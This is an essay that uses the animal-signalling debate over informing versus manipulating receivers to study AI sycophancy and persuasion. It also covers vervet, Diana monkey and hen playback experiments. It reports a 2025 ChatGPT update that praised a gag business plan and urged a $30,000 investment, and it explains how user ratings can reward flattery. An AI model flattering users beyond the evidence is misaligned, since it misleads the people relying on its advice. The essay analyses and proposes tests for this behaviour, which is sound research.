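# Do AI systems inform their users or only move them? The animal-signalling distinction as a test of persuasion and sycophancy

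## What is the difference between informing someone and moving them?

A message informs someone if it makes their beliefs about the world more accurate, and moves them if it gets them to believe or do something, whether or not it also informs them. Biologists have argued since the 1970s over which effect explains animal signals, and have designed experiments to separate the two. People who study AI systems face a similar question, because chatbots give advice and users act on it. The two fields have developed largely separately, so applying the biologists' methods to chatbots means extending them beyond the cases they were designed for.

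Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant about her plan to open a bakery. The assistant says the plan is sound, and she invests $20,000. One kind of assistant would say this after comparing the rent with the likely sales, and would have warned her if the rent had been twice as high. Another kind calls every plan sound. Both give her the same answer and she makes the same investment, so her investment does not show which kind she consulted. Neither does the bakery's success or failure, since a business can thrive after worthless advice and fail after careful advice.

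Something close to the second kind of assistant reached the public in April 2025. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described a Reddit user who had presented ChatGPT with a gag business idea, selling excrement on a stick. The chatbot called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. The absurdity of the plan makes it obvious that the praise was undeserved, which would be harder to tell if the plan were for an ordinary bakery.

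### Terms from the study of animals

The sender is the party that produces a signal, and the receiver is the party that perceives it and may respond. Stegmann (2013), in *Introduction*, a primer on animal communication, gives the example of fireflies. A male emits pulses of light, and a female perceives them and flashes back, which makes her the sender. In the bakery case, the assistant is the sender and the woman is the receiver.

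A signal is an act or structure that selection has favoured because of its effect on receivers. Biologists still dispute whether the definition should also mention information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* (2024) sets out both kinds. A cue is something a receiver can learn from even though selection did not favour it for that effect. Billings and Blumstein's *Communication* (2019) gives the example of an owl that finds a mouse by the movement of the grass. The grass moves because the mouse is foraging, and the mouse gains nothing from the owl's attention.

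A rattlesnake's rattle is both a signal and a cue. Rattling probably evolved because it wards off predators, which makes it a signal. The click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and a warm snake is more agile and more dangerous than a cold one. California ground squirrels, which often harass rattlesnakes, can therefore use the click rate to judge how dangerous a snake is. The click rate is a cue to temperature because it did not evolve to tell squirrels how warm the snake is.

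Swaisgood, Rowe and Owings (1999) tested whether squirrels use such differences by playing recorded rattles and control sounds to free-living animals. The squirrels flagged their tails more at rattles than at plain tones, and more at the rattles of warm snakes than of cold ones. Many of the differences in their behaviour lasted up to ten minutes after the sound stopped. Warm snakes also rattle more loudly, as Stegmann notes, so the squirrels may have been responding to volume as well as click rate.

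In *Frequency modulation of rattlesnake acoustic display affects acoustic distance perception in humans*, Forsthofer, Schutte and colleagues (2021) found that rattlesnakes speed up to about 40 shakes a second as a threat approaches, then jump abruptly to between 60 and 100. People who heard the jump in a virtual-reality experiment suddenly had the impression that the snake was closer. The jump looks like part of the signal, while the effect of temperature on the click rate remains a cue.

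An assistant's reply could combine the two in a similar way. An assistant might approve every business plan but happen to attach more conditions to the weak ones. Its approval would not indicate a plan's quality, but a user who had noticed the pattern could still learn something by counting the conditions.

Coercion is different again, because it changes what happens to the receiver by force. The standard illustration is a remark by the ethologist Cullen, which Scarantino (2013), in *Animal communication as information-mediated influence*, takes from Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. Telling a man to go jump in the lake is a signal, but pushing him in is not. If he obeys the command, he gets into the water using his own muscles, whereas the push uses someone else's.

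The boundary is less clear than the example suggests. Scarantino points out that a stag which keeps being shoved backwards eventually gives up the contest, and giving up is the stag's own response. Shoving probably evolved partly because rivals respond to it like this, so a definition of signals based only on evolved effects and evolved responses would include shoving. He therefore requires that a signal be specialised for influencing receivers by carrying information to them. An assistant that only writes text cannot physically push anyone into an investment, but one that moved money out of the woman's bank account without asking would come much closer to pushing her.

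### Information and influence

Information is the change a message makes to the probabilities of states of the world, given what the receiver already knows. In Scarantino's notation, X carries information about Y if and only if P(Y given X) differs from P(Y). In his example, a male bird has a 0.5 probability of being healthy, given what a female already knows. If a certain mating call raises that probability to 0.9, the call carries information about his health.

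The same arithmetic works for the bakery, although he does not apply it to chatbots. Suppose 50 of 100 business plans are sound. A discriminating assistant approves 45 of the sound plans and 5 of the unsound ones. Of the 50 plans it approves, 45 are sound, so its approval raises the probability that a plan is sound from 0.5 to 0.9. An assistant that approves all 100 leaves the probability at 0.5, so its approval carries no information about soundness.

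Influence is the change a message makes to what the receiver believes or does, whether or not that change tracks the facts. If the woman becomes 90 per cent confident after hearing from either assistant, both have influenced her belief equally. Their messages still carry different information, because Scarantino's definition uses the probabilities that a rational receiver would hold given the evidence and her background knowledge. She is mistaken to trust the indiscriminate assistant, because its approval is not evidence.

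If a competent accountant has already checked the bakery plan, the woman may learn very little from the discriminating assistant's approval, because what a message adds depends on what she knew before. An assistant can also give a wrong verdict and still be informative. The discriminating assistant approves 5 bad plans in every 100, and its approval is still worth having. How informative an assistant is depends on how its verdicts vary across plans, which the woman cannot see from a single conversation. Both quantities can be measured in more refined ways, but this example is enough to show that they can differ.

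### Language models and what their users reward

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. It writes by adding one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not yet at answering requests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps in how the company trains its models. Developers train the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then they have it answer prompts, rate the answers, and adjust the model so that highly rated answers become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. In preference training, the ratings come from people or from a model that predicts what people would rate highly.

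People can rate a reply only on what they know at the time. The woman with the bakery plan can click a thumbs-up as soon as she reads the reply, months before she sells any bread. If encouraging replies earn more approval than accurate ones, training on those ratings pushes the model toward encouragement. Ratings can also reward accuracy when the rater can check it, so preference training alone does not show that a model merely pleases its users.

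Users' sincere approval can be a poor guide to whether a model serves them well, as it was in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The training for the update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later wrote that its changes, taken together, had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it within days.

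### Why the usual scores leave the question open

Persuasion means using a message of any kind to change what a person believes or does. A friend who shows you a ruinous clause in a lease persuades you, and so does a salesman who invents a rival buyer. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that a person can scrutinise, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason.

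Researchers commonly score persuasion by how far attitudes move. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes attitude change as a shift in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, idea or policy. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to mark their belief on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after they either chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. Finance was one of the three subjects. Participants then did tasks, including one involving money, that tested whether they would act on their view. The researchers named their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because both persuasive and manipulative content could have produced it. A participant who moves 20 points toward an investment gets the same score whether the argument that moved her was good or bad.

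Measuring actions instead of attitudes does not solve this problem. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points over a control group. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that raised signing most. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

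One result in that work comes closer to separating information from other means of persuasion. Instructing the models to supply information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, against 0.07 for other instructions, but it did not increase signing any further. Information may have changed minds while something else produced action. However, "information" here means a conversation packed with checkable factual claims, and checkable claims can be false, so participants who reported learning a lot may have learned things that were untrue. The result separates one style of argument from others but doesn't show whether accurate and inaccurate advice differ in their effects.

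Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the evidence supports. It can occur without much persuasion in the usual sense, since a user who hears her own opinion repeated may not change it, though she may become surer of it or act on it sooner. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that the factual part of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

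A simple score for sycophancy is the share of answers in which the model agrees with the user's stated view. But users are often right, and the score ignores whether the evidence supports their view, which the definition depends on. If the users in a test are right about 80 questions in 100, a perfectly accurate model agrees with them 80 times. A model that agrees on 80 questions chosen at random gets the same score, though its agreement is no evidence that they are right. A model that contradicts every user scores zero for sycophancy, but it is no more useful to the woman with the bakery than one that approves every plan.

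### Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test compares what happened with what would have happened had one thing been different. Some definitions of communication already use this idea. In a definition from Ruxton and Schaefer, listed by Billings and Blumstein, a change in the perceiver's behaviour is a difference from how the perceiver would have behaved if the informer's traits had been different.

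Nobody can observe the same woman both hearing the advice and not hearing it, so experimenters randomly assign people to groups that differ on average only in what the experiment varies. In the petition experiments, the control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The 19.7 points are an estimate of what the persuasive conversation added and are good evidence of influence. Experimenters had told the models to persuade, and the result does not show whether the models would have argued differently if the case for the petition had been weaker.

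To learn whether a signal carries information, one has to vary the facts. Researchers did something similar in the squirrel experiment when they replaced the rattle of a warm snake with that of a cold one. An experimenter could resubmit the bakery plan in the same words but with the rent doubled. If the higher rent would ruin the business and the assistant still calls the plan sound, its approval did not depend on the rent. The experimenter could then restore the original rent and have the woman sound doubtful about her own idea. If the assistant's verdict turned negative, it would have depended on her mood.

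A language model is easier to study here than an animal, because an experimenter can restart it from the same state, change one line of the prompt, and repeat the comparison often enough to average out chance variation in its answers. The user's response is harder to study. An assistant's verdict may follow the facts closely, while the user invests because she liked its tone. To find that out, an experimenter has to compare how people respond to the same analysis with and without the praise.

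A message can both inform someone and move them. Scarantino defines signalling as influence by means of information, so on his account informing a receiver is one way to move it. A warning about a bad lease, for example, is supposed to change what the tenant does. The useful question about an AI assistant is often how much of its effect comes from information and how much from everything else in the message.

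Sometimes it is easy to calculate how much each part of a reply moved someone. Say the woman would have invested $5,000 with no advice, $15,000 after a plain and accurate analysis, and $20,000 after the same analysis with praise added. The whole reply moved her by $15,000, with $10,000 due to the analysis and $5,000 to the praise. Suppose instead that she would never have read the analysis without the compliment at the top, and that the compliment alone would have left her at $5,000. Then removing either part removes the whole effect, and there is no single correct way to divide the $15,000 between the analysis and the praise.

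## Do animal signals inform receivers or manipulate them?

Many animal signals both inform receivers and manipulate them. Since the 1970s, biologists have argued mainly over which of these explains why signals exist. Selection might favour a call because it informs other animals, or because it gets them to do something that helps the caller. The answer affects how much we can conclude when animals keep responding to a signal.

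### From Otte to Krebs and Dawkins

In 1974 the biologist Daniel Otte defined signals as features of an animal's behaviour, physiology or body that natural selection had shaped or kept "because they convey information to other organisms". *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) explains that Otte also required the sender to benefit. Chemicals in human sweat may attract disease-carrying mosquitoes, but they are not signals, because attracting mosquitoes does not benefit the person sweating. Body size is a cue rather than a signal, because it did not evolve to inform rivals.

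Many early animal behaviour researchers assumed, often without saying so, that behaviour evolves toward what is best for the group or the species. On that assumption, informative signals need no special explanation. By the 1970s, most biologists had come to think that selection acts mainly on individuals. An individual can often gain by misleading another, so biologists needed to explain why a sender would give away accurate information. Scarantino gives the example of an unhealthy male bird, who gains nothing by advertising his condition to females and does better with a call that passes for a healthy male's.

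In *Animal signals: Information or manipulation?* (1978), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs started from the premise that selection favours behaviour that helps the actor survive and reproduce, so cooperation always needs explaining. They concluded that a signal should spread if it changes the receiver's behaviour to the sender's advantage, whatever it does for the receiver, and they defined communication in those terms. A male cricket could in principle roll a female along the ground to his burrow, but if he sings, she walks there herself. The sender has to benefit only on average. An alarm call, for example, sometimes leads the predator to the caller. Dawkins and Krebs thought that any information animals did share was likely to be false, and that it was "probably better to abandon the concept of information altogether".

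The ethologist Robert Hinde objected in 1981 that the 1978 paper had attacked a straw man. Ethologists, he wrote, had emphasised displays by animals torn between attacking and retreating. An animal in that state cannot predict its own next move, let alone inform a rival of it. Searcy and Nowicki grant Hinde's point about the history, but they think the paper discredited the idea of signalling as a cooperative exchange, regardless of who had held it.

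Research on threat displays at first seemed to support Dawkins and Krebs. If the animal willing to fight hardest wins a contest, an animal that reveals how far it will go lets its rival win by going slightly further. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) describes a 1979 analysis in which Peter Caryl found that few, if any, of birds' threat displays led to an attack more than half the time. In the early 2000s, other researchers re-examined Caryl's conclusions and pointed out that the displays consistently predicted escalation, though poorly. A poor predictor still carries some information in Scarantino's sense, because it changes the probability of an attack.

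Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, gave receivers a more active part. They called them "mind-readers", meaning only that receivers use statistical regularities to predict what another animal will do next. For instance, small movements of a dog's lips once reliably preceded a bite, and a rival that noticed them could get away in time. But when rivals respond to the lips, a dog can drive them off by baring its teeth, whether or not it is about to bite. Receivers' attention to useful cues gives a manipulator something to exploit. Receivers that detect the bluff then do better, and each side keeps evolving in response to the other.

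Krebs and Dawkins expected the result to depend on how far the two animals' interests agree. Noble summarises their prediction in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. Conflict should lead to signals that demand ever more of the sender, and common interests to signals that demand little, which Krebs and Dawkins called "conspiratorial whispers". Hurd points to exceptions. Toxic prey and their predators have little conflict, since neither gains from an attack, yet the prey's warning signals are often exaggerated. Some of the least demanding signals seem to occur in fights, perhaps because both rivals would rather avoid injury.

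Amotz Zahavi had already suggested, in 1975, that a signal could stay reliable, even though senders would gain by exaggerating, if it handicapped the sender. Later versions made the handicap greater for poor-quality senders. Suppose a display brings any male matings worth 10 units of reproductive success, but the handicap takes away 4 units from a strong male and 12 from a weak one. The strong male gains 6 by displaying and the weak one loses 2, so only strong males should display, and females can rely on the signal. Biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Alan Grafen published models in which this kind of signalling was stable. Opinion then moved back toward expecting signals to be reliable. Physical limits can also keep a signal honest. For example, a small toad has trouble faking the deep croak of a large one because of the physics of sound production.

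### The case against information

Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan renewed the criticism of using information to explain animal signals in *What do animal signals mean?* (2009). Owren, Rendall and Ryan made the case at greater length in *Redefining animal signaling* (2010). They complain that Otte and later authors never defined information, so nobody can test whether a particular display carries any. Researchers, they argue, end up reasoning in a circle: the display is obviously a signal, signals transmit information, and so the display transmits information.

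Biologists who wanted a more rigorous basis for the idea of information often cited Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, which he developed at Bell Labs to study the capacity of telephone lines. In that theory, one event carries information about another to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the other. Shannon's co-author Warren Weaver warned against confusing information with meaning, since a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry the same amount of information. Owren and colleagues argue that biologists cite this statistical theory but then treat information as content that the sender encodes in a call and the receiver decodes.

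They trace this picture to human language and think it fits animals badly. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different kinds of predator, and other vervets respond to each call with a suitable escape, so the calls look like words. But infant vervets produce recognisable alarm calls before they know how to respond to them, whereas children understand words before they can say them. The infants also give "eagle" calls to falling leaves and "leopard" calls to passing warthogs. In monkeys generally, calling depends mainly on brain structures involved in emotion, which makes it more like human laughter or crying than speech.

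Owren and colleagues therefore define signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or body features, typical of the species, to influence what another individual does now or later. The receiver need not benefit, and its response need not have evolved for the purpose. They accept that a blow can be a signal if the behaviour is specialised for influencing others, so they give up the distinction between telling a man to jump in the lake and pushing him in.

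Scarantino (2010), in *Animal communication between information and influence*, agreed that biologists had used the word "information" loosely but saw no reason to drop it. On his account, a call can carry information about a predator as smoke carries information about fire, through a reliable correlation. This requires no code, and the sender need not know what its call indicates. Owren and colleagues are closer to this position than their rhetoric suggests. They are willing to measure how strongly a courtship display correlates with the male's quality, and they call such correlations Shannon information, but they object to making the transmission of information the defining function of signals.

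If any change in probabilities counts as information, the concept is still too broad to explain why signals evolve. In *Animals in translation*, Font and Carazo (2010) imagine a male that repeats his territorial call many times. A listener that has heard the earlier calls already knows he holds a territory. The latest call may reduce her uncertainty only about something trivial, such as whether she is still alive. To explain why she responds to such calls at all, a biologist has to identify which information is useful to her.

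### Why receivers keep responding

Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, replied that the critics treated receivers as automata that senders could control. But receivers also evolve, as Seyfarth and colleagues illustrate with an imagined frog species in which deep calls make rivals retreat. If deep-voiced males are stronger, a frog that retreats avoids fights it would probably lose, and selection preserves the response. If a deep voice is unrelated to strength, a frog that retreats gives up contests it could have won. Frogs that judge their opponents by some other cue then have an advantage, even if deep sounds strongly affect the nervous system.

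Seyfarth and colleagues also point out that animals can resist signals that are hard to ignore. Primate mothers wean their infants partly by ceasing to respond to their cries, although the critics had described how repeated cries become so unpleasant that a mother lets her infant nurse. The same sound can also produce different responses. A vervet on the ground that hears an eagle alarm looks up or runs into a bush, while one already in a bush typically does nothing.

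Behind this reply is a general argument that Searcy and Nowicki had made in 2005. It has four steps:

1. If a signal gives receivers no useful information on average, those that ignore it do better than those that respond.
2. Receivers therefore evolve to ignore it.
3. Once receivers ignore it, senders gain nothing by producing it.
4. Senders therefore stop, and the signalling system disappears.

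Animals keep signalling, so receivers must on average be getting useful information. This argument is persuasive as an account of a general tendency, but each step relies on a condition that can fail.

An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a worm and eats fish that come to investigate. Fish never benefit from approaching a lure, but they keep doing it because they cannot tell lures from worms, and most worm-like objects are worms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fish gains 1 unit by eating a worm and loses 30 by being eaten. If 2 in 100 worm-like objects are lures, the average gain per approach, counting both worms and lures, is (98 − 60)/100, or 0.38 units. If 4 in 100 are lures, the fish loses 0.24 units on average and should stop approaching. The lure can therefore keep working without giving fish useful information, as long as it stays rare.

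Searcy and Nowicki allow for some deception. They count a signal as "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it. The lure fails that standard if the average covers only lures. The fish does better by responding if the average also includes real worms, but worms are not signalling to the fish. So the argument explains why the fish's response survives, but it does not show that every signal exploiting that response is informative.

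Deception can be common when receivers lose little by believing a false signal. Hurd describes studies of birds in which about half the alarm calls came when no predator was present, giving the caller a chance to take food while the rest of the flock hid. Fleeing at every call can still be worthwhile, because a bird may miss only a mouthful of food by fleeing from a false alarm but could be killed if it ignores a real one.

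Receivers may not evolve to ignore a signal that harms them, because the same response may benefit them in another setting. Owren and colleagues give the example of fish whose light-sensitive cells help them detect prey. Those cells also make certain colours stand out, and males have evolved such colours, which females notice. Suppose that this sensitivity raised a female's fitness by 10 units through extra food but lowered it by 2 by drawing her to worse mates. A female without it would choose better mates but still end up 8 units worse off. Selection would therefore preserve the sensitivity, and males would keep their advantage. A female would do better still if she responded to the colour in prey but not in males, though that requires a suitable mutation whose own drawbacks are not too great.

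Owren and colleagues think constraints like this probably often leave receivers at some disadvantage. They give reasons to expect this but don't estimate how often it happens. Seyfarth and colleagues show that many receivers respond flexibly, which makes it unlikely that receivers are generally trapped but cannot rule out particular cases.

Whether a signal informs or misleads receivers may depend on how long they have had to adapt to it, since counter-adaptation takes generations. Font and Carazo describe how rivals in many species turn side-on to each other, and some flatten their bodies to look larger. The first animals to do this would have seemed bigger than they were. Once every male did it, the biggest males again had the biggest outlines, and a rival could judge size from the display. A raised crest or extended fin could then start the process again. Font and Carazo admit that the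 details may be speculative. If they are roughly right, a biologist who studied such a display before it had spread to every male would find that it worked by misleading receivers.

The last two steps of the argument that senders would stop signalling assume that a signal has one audience and takes energy to produce. A song that females ignore could persist because it keeps rival males away. A display that takes almost no energy might disappear very slowly, if at all.

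Even with these conditions, the argument is a strong reason to doubt that the information in signals is generally false. A response that does receivers more harm than good, across everything that triggers it, should not last indefinitely if they can evolve a better one. But the argument does not show that any particular signal is informative. None of these biologists discusses AI assistants, but the same inference would be weaker if applied to AI. People may keep following an assistant's advice on business plans because it is usually right, or because the assistant is useful for other things and they cannot tell which of its advice is bad. They also have not had generations in which to evolve a defence.

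### Combining information and influence

Font and Carazo describe communication as a trade in which senders influence receivers and receivers gain information. They prefer to say that receivers extract information, rather than that senders transmit it, because receivers often extract it against the sender's interests. Eavesdroppers, for example, learn from signals meant for others.

They separate useful from trivial information by defining functional information as any attribute of the sender or its surroundings that correlates with the signal's design and explains why the response to the signal evolved or persists. In the frog example, this would be the caller's strength. The call also shows that the caller is awake, but that is not why rivals retreat. They define a signal as an act or structure that affects others' behaviour, evolved or persists because of those effects, and works because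 it makes functional information available to receivers.

Font and Carazo acknowledge that this definition excludes deceptive signals. They discuss the bolas spider, which releases a chemical that male moths cannot distinguish from the scent of a female. The males approach because such a scent usually leads to a female, and the spider's deception depends on this.

Scarantino classifies deception differently. He arrived at his view by criticising the definition of a signal that John Maynard Smith and David Harper published in 2003. They defined a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and is effective because the receiver's response has also evolved. The last condition could require only that the response depend on a brain and senses that evolved for some reason, or it could require, more strictly, that the response evolved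 specifically as a response to that signal.

The anglerfish lure is a signal on the loose reading but not on the strict one, because fish evolved to approach worms, not lures. Scarantino thinks any good definition should count the lure as a signal. A stag's shoving and mutual grooming are signals on both readings. An animal that grooms a partner makes the partner more likely to groom it later, and grooming probably evolved partly for that reason. The definition therefore includes some acts that work through their physical effect on the receiver.

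Thom Scott-Phillips defended the strict reading against the grooming example. He argued that animals return grooming to invite more of it, so the return did not evolve as a response to the first act. Scarantino replies that the definition places no limit on why a response evolved. Returned grooming can be a specific response to the first act and also serve to bring about the next round.

Scarantino's own requirement, that signals influence receivers by carrying information, excludes shoving and grooming. Shoving works by force, and grooming works by the benefit it delivers. The lure meets the requirement because the sight of something worm-like makes it more probable that a worm is present, even on occasions when there is no worm.

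One difficulty is that a shove also carries information, since the loser learns which stag is stronger. Scarantino answers that this information is a by-product of what shoving is specialised to do. But to decide what an act is specialised to do, biologists must know how it evolved, and he concedes that they rarely provide compelling evidence of that. His definition is clear in principle, but it may be hard to apply to a particular display.

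### Where the dispute stands

Biologists on both sides accept that selection acts separately on senders and receivers, and that signals can correlate with facts that matter to receivers. They disagree about whether information belongs in the definition of a signal. They also disagree about how often receivers are stuck with responses that harm them, a question no definition can settle.

Some of the recent debate is about comparing animal signals with language. Gasparri (2025), in *Animal metasemantics*, describes a surge of proposals to analyse these signals with concepts from linguistics, such as reference and entailment. He is open to the idea but sets conditions. For example, a borrowed term should explain something that a plainer one would not, and researchers should be able to say exactly when it applies.

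One of Gasparri's examples is the alarm system of Campbell's monkeys, which call "krak" for predators on the ground and "hok" for predators in the canopy. Adding "-oo" makes a call less specific, so the monkeys also use "hok-oo" for disturbances in the canopy that are not predators. The researchers who described this called "-oo" a suffix. Gasparri doubts that this term explains more than "a call-final unit with regular effects" would. He also worries that biologists will go from saying that the calls behave as if they had the structure of words to saying that they behave that way because they have it. In 2010, Owren and colleagues made the same complaint about the concept of information.

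Gasparri lists several candidates for the content of an animal signal, including a change in the probability that a predator is present, the sender's emotional state, and the influence the signal typically has on others. He does not try to decide among them.

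## Which experiments tell the two apart in animals?

The best way to tell the two apart is to play the same call to listeners that differ in what they already know. Listeners that already have the information should respond less if the call works by informing them, but about as much as the others if it works through the direct effect of its sound. Researchers have also used different sounds with the same meaning, callers with a history of false alarms, and sounds that no male of the species makes. Most of the results favour information, but research on frogs provides good evidence for direct effects of sound.

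### Alarm calls with no predator present

In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler published experiments on the alarm calls of wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. In *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys*, Allen (2013) calls the papers instant classics, and many other researchers took up the method.

Vervets on the ground tend to run up a tree when there is a leopard about, look up or run into a bush for an eagle, and look down for a snake. Another monkey's alarm call might prompt these responses, but so might the sight of the predator itself, or of a neighbour running. The researchers therefore played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was there. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call, and counted a response if at least one monkey showed it for longer afterwards. These are the numbers of trials with each response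 when the monkeys were on the ground (a trial could count in more than one column):

| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

A frightened monkey might call more loudly or for longer, so the researchers evened out the loudness in some trials and used short and long versions of each call. The monkeys still responded according to the type of call, so they were not just responding to how frightened the caller sounded. They also cannot have been responding to a predator they had seen.

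However, each call might trigger its own fixed reaction, which a biologist who explains signals by influence alone could accept. The playbacks also show only how listeners respond to the calls. An alarm carries information about leopards only if monkeys give it more often when leopards are present, and the researchers had to establish that by observation. Adults gave 64 per cent of 122 well-documented alarm calls in response to four species: leopards, martial eagles, pythons and baboons. They regularly saw more than 100 other species without calling.

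Observation cannot easily show which feature of a danger the caller responds to, because a leopard and an eagle differ both in kind and in where they attack from. Zuberbühler (2005), in *Linguistic prerequisites in the primate lineage*, describes an experiment that separated these features for Diana monkeys in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. He played leopard growls or eagle shrieks from about 25 or 75 metres away, and from about 2 or 30 metres above the ground, testing each combination on five to seven groups. The monkeys' alarm calls depended on the kind of predator, not on its distance or height. California ground squirrels seem to call according to how close a predator is rather than what kind it is.

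### The same call when the listener already knows

Roosters give a distinctive call when they find food, and hens that hear it search the ground. In a study published in 2007, Chris and Linda Evans asked whether this was a reflex. In half of their tests, they let a hen find three kernels of corn before playing the call. This was enough to show her that food was around but too little to fill her up, according to *Chicken talk* in Science News Explores. The researchers tested 17 birds, UPI reported in 2006, before the study was published. Hens that had found no corn searched for 7.5 seconds on average, Milius reported in *Science News*, while those that had found some searched for less than 3 seconds.

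The call was the same in both conditions, so a fixed reaction to its sound cannot explain the difference. The Evanses also played a rooster's alarm call for a ground predator, and the hens responded to it the same way whether or not they had found corn. This suggests that finding corn had not made them less responsive to sounds in general.

One would expect this result if the call informs hens. Suppose the call raises the probability of food nearby from 0.2 to 0.8. If finding corn has already raised it that far, the call may add nothing.

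It is less clear that the call is specifically about food. In *Hens vary their vocal repertoire and structure*, researchers taught 12 hens that certain sounds meant a reward was coming. The hens gave "food calls" while waiting for mealworms or ordinary feed, but also while waiting for dustbathing material. These calls came from hens, not a rooster, so they don't undermine the Evanses' result. But they suggest that a listener may learn only that something good is available, and that she learns much the same from finding corn.

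Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, report a similar experiment with baboons. A dominant female that has attacked a subordinate sometimes grunts to her afterwards. Some time after a fight, the researchers played a recording of the dominant female's scream to her victim. A baboon attacked by a higher-ranking animal often screams and then threatens a lower-ranking one, so the scream could mean that the dominant female was about to threaten her victim.

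In 15 pairs, the subordinate looked towards the loudspeaker for less time if the dominant female had grunted to her since the fight. After a grunt, her response did not differ significantly from her response when the two had not interacted for at least 90 minutes. Critics of the view that signals carry information often cite screams as sounds that directly affect the nervous system, but the effect of this scream depended on whether the dominant female had grunted quietly to the subordinate some minutes before.

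The design is weaker than the hen experiment's because the researchers did not choose which fights ended with a grunt. The subordinate may have relaxed because of something else the dominant female did. The researchers tested whether her coming close was enough, and found that subordinates still responded strongly if she had approached without grunting.

### Different sounds with the same meaning

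Female Diana monkeys give many eagle alarm calls when they hear an eagle shriek. If they hear it again from the same place a few minutes later, they call very little, presumably because they have already warned both the group and the eagle. Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999), in *Conceptual semantics in a nonhuman primate*, used this drop in calling to test what the monkeys learn from an alarm call. They played a male's eagle alarm, waited five minutes, and then played an eagle's shrieks. Females that had learned from the alarm that an eagle was nearby should call very little at the shrieks, even though the two sounds are nothing alike.

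Female monkeys called little at the sound of an eagle when the researchers had first played an eagle alarm, but responded strongly when the first sound was a leopard alarm. Tests with leopard growls gave the equivalent result. The monkeys' response to the second sound therefore depended on whether the first had already warned them of that predator.

A follow-up used the alarms of Campbell's monkeys, which often travel with Diana monkeys. In *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, Zuberbühler compared 12 Diana monkey groups that heard an eagle alarm before the eagle with 7 that heard a leopard alarm first. He also compared 11 groups that heard a leopard alarm before the leopard with 12 that heard an eagle alarm first. In both comparisons, groups that had heard the matching alarm gave significantly fewer alarm calls for the predator. The evidence is modest because the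 differences only just passed the usual threshold on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass when the result goes the predicted way. Zuberbühler also had few recordings of each kind, so an oddity in one of them could have affected many trials.

The monkeys were not simply tired of calling in general, because they had also called a great deal after the non-matching alarm. They might have been tired of one particular call, though. Females that heard an eagle alarm had usually just given eagle alarms themselves, and the experiment measured whether they gave more eagle alarms.

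Another of Zuberbühler's experiments makes this explanation less likely. Male Campbell's monkeys give two low "booms" before their alarm calls when the disturbance is not an immediate danger, such as a falling tree. He played the same recorded alarms to groups of Diana monkeys, either alone or 25 seconds after booms, with seven or nine groups in each condition. The females gave significantly fewer alarm calls when they had heard the booms. Booms alone had no noticeable effect on their calling, so the females had not tired themselves out by calling before the alarms played.

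Zuberbühler concludes that an alarm brings to mind a representation of the predator. A learned association between alarms and predators might produce the same behaviour, but the alarm would inform listeners in either case. *Aping Language* (Rendall, 2021) describes how the 1980 vervet paper set off a long search for language-like meaning in animals, but the case that alarms inform does not depend on that search succeeding.

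### A caller with a history of false alarms

In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth published an experiment that gave vervet monkeys a reason to disregard one member of their group. While that monkey was out of sight, the researchers repeatedly played a recording of one of its calls when nothing justified it. The listeners stopped responding. That alone proves little, because animals get used to many repeated sounds, so the researchers then played a different call from the same monkey.

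Female vervets often give a long trill, a "wrr", when another group enters their range. If the encounter turns aggressive, they often give a "chutter", which sounds quite different. Cheney and Seyfarth write that monkeys that had learned to ignore a female's wrrs responded just as weakly to her chutters. But monkeys that had learned to ignore an individual's leopard alarms still responded strongly to that individual's eagle alarms. Allen, who helped plan the experiments, adds that the monkeys kept responding to other callers.

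The chutter did not revive the listeners' interest, as it should have if they had merely got used to the sound of a wrr. They also did not ignore the eagle alarm, as they should have if they had stopped paying attention to the caller altogether. They seem to have learned that one monkey was unreliable about one subject. As with the Diana monkeys, they need not have reasoned this out. Wrrs and chutters occur in similar situations, and Allen acknowledges that a behaviourist could explain the result by an association between the two calls.

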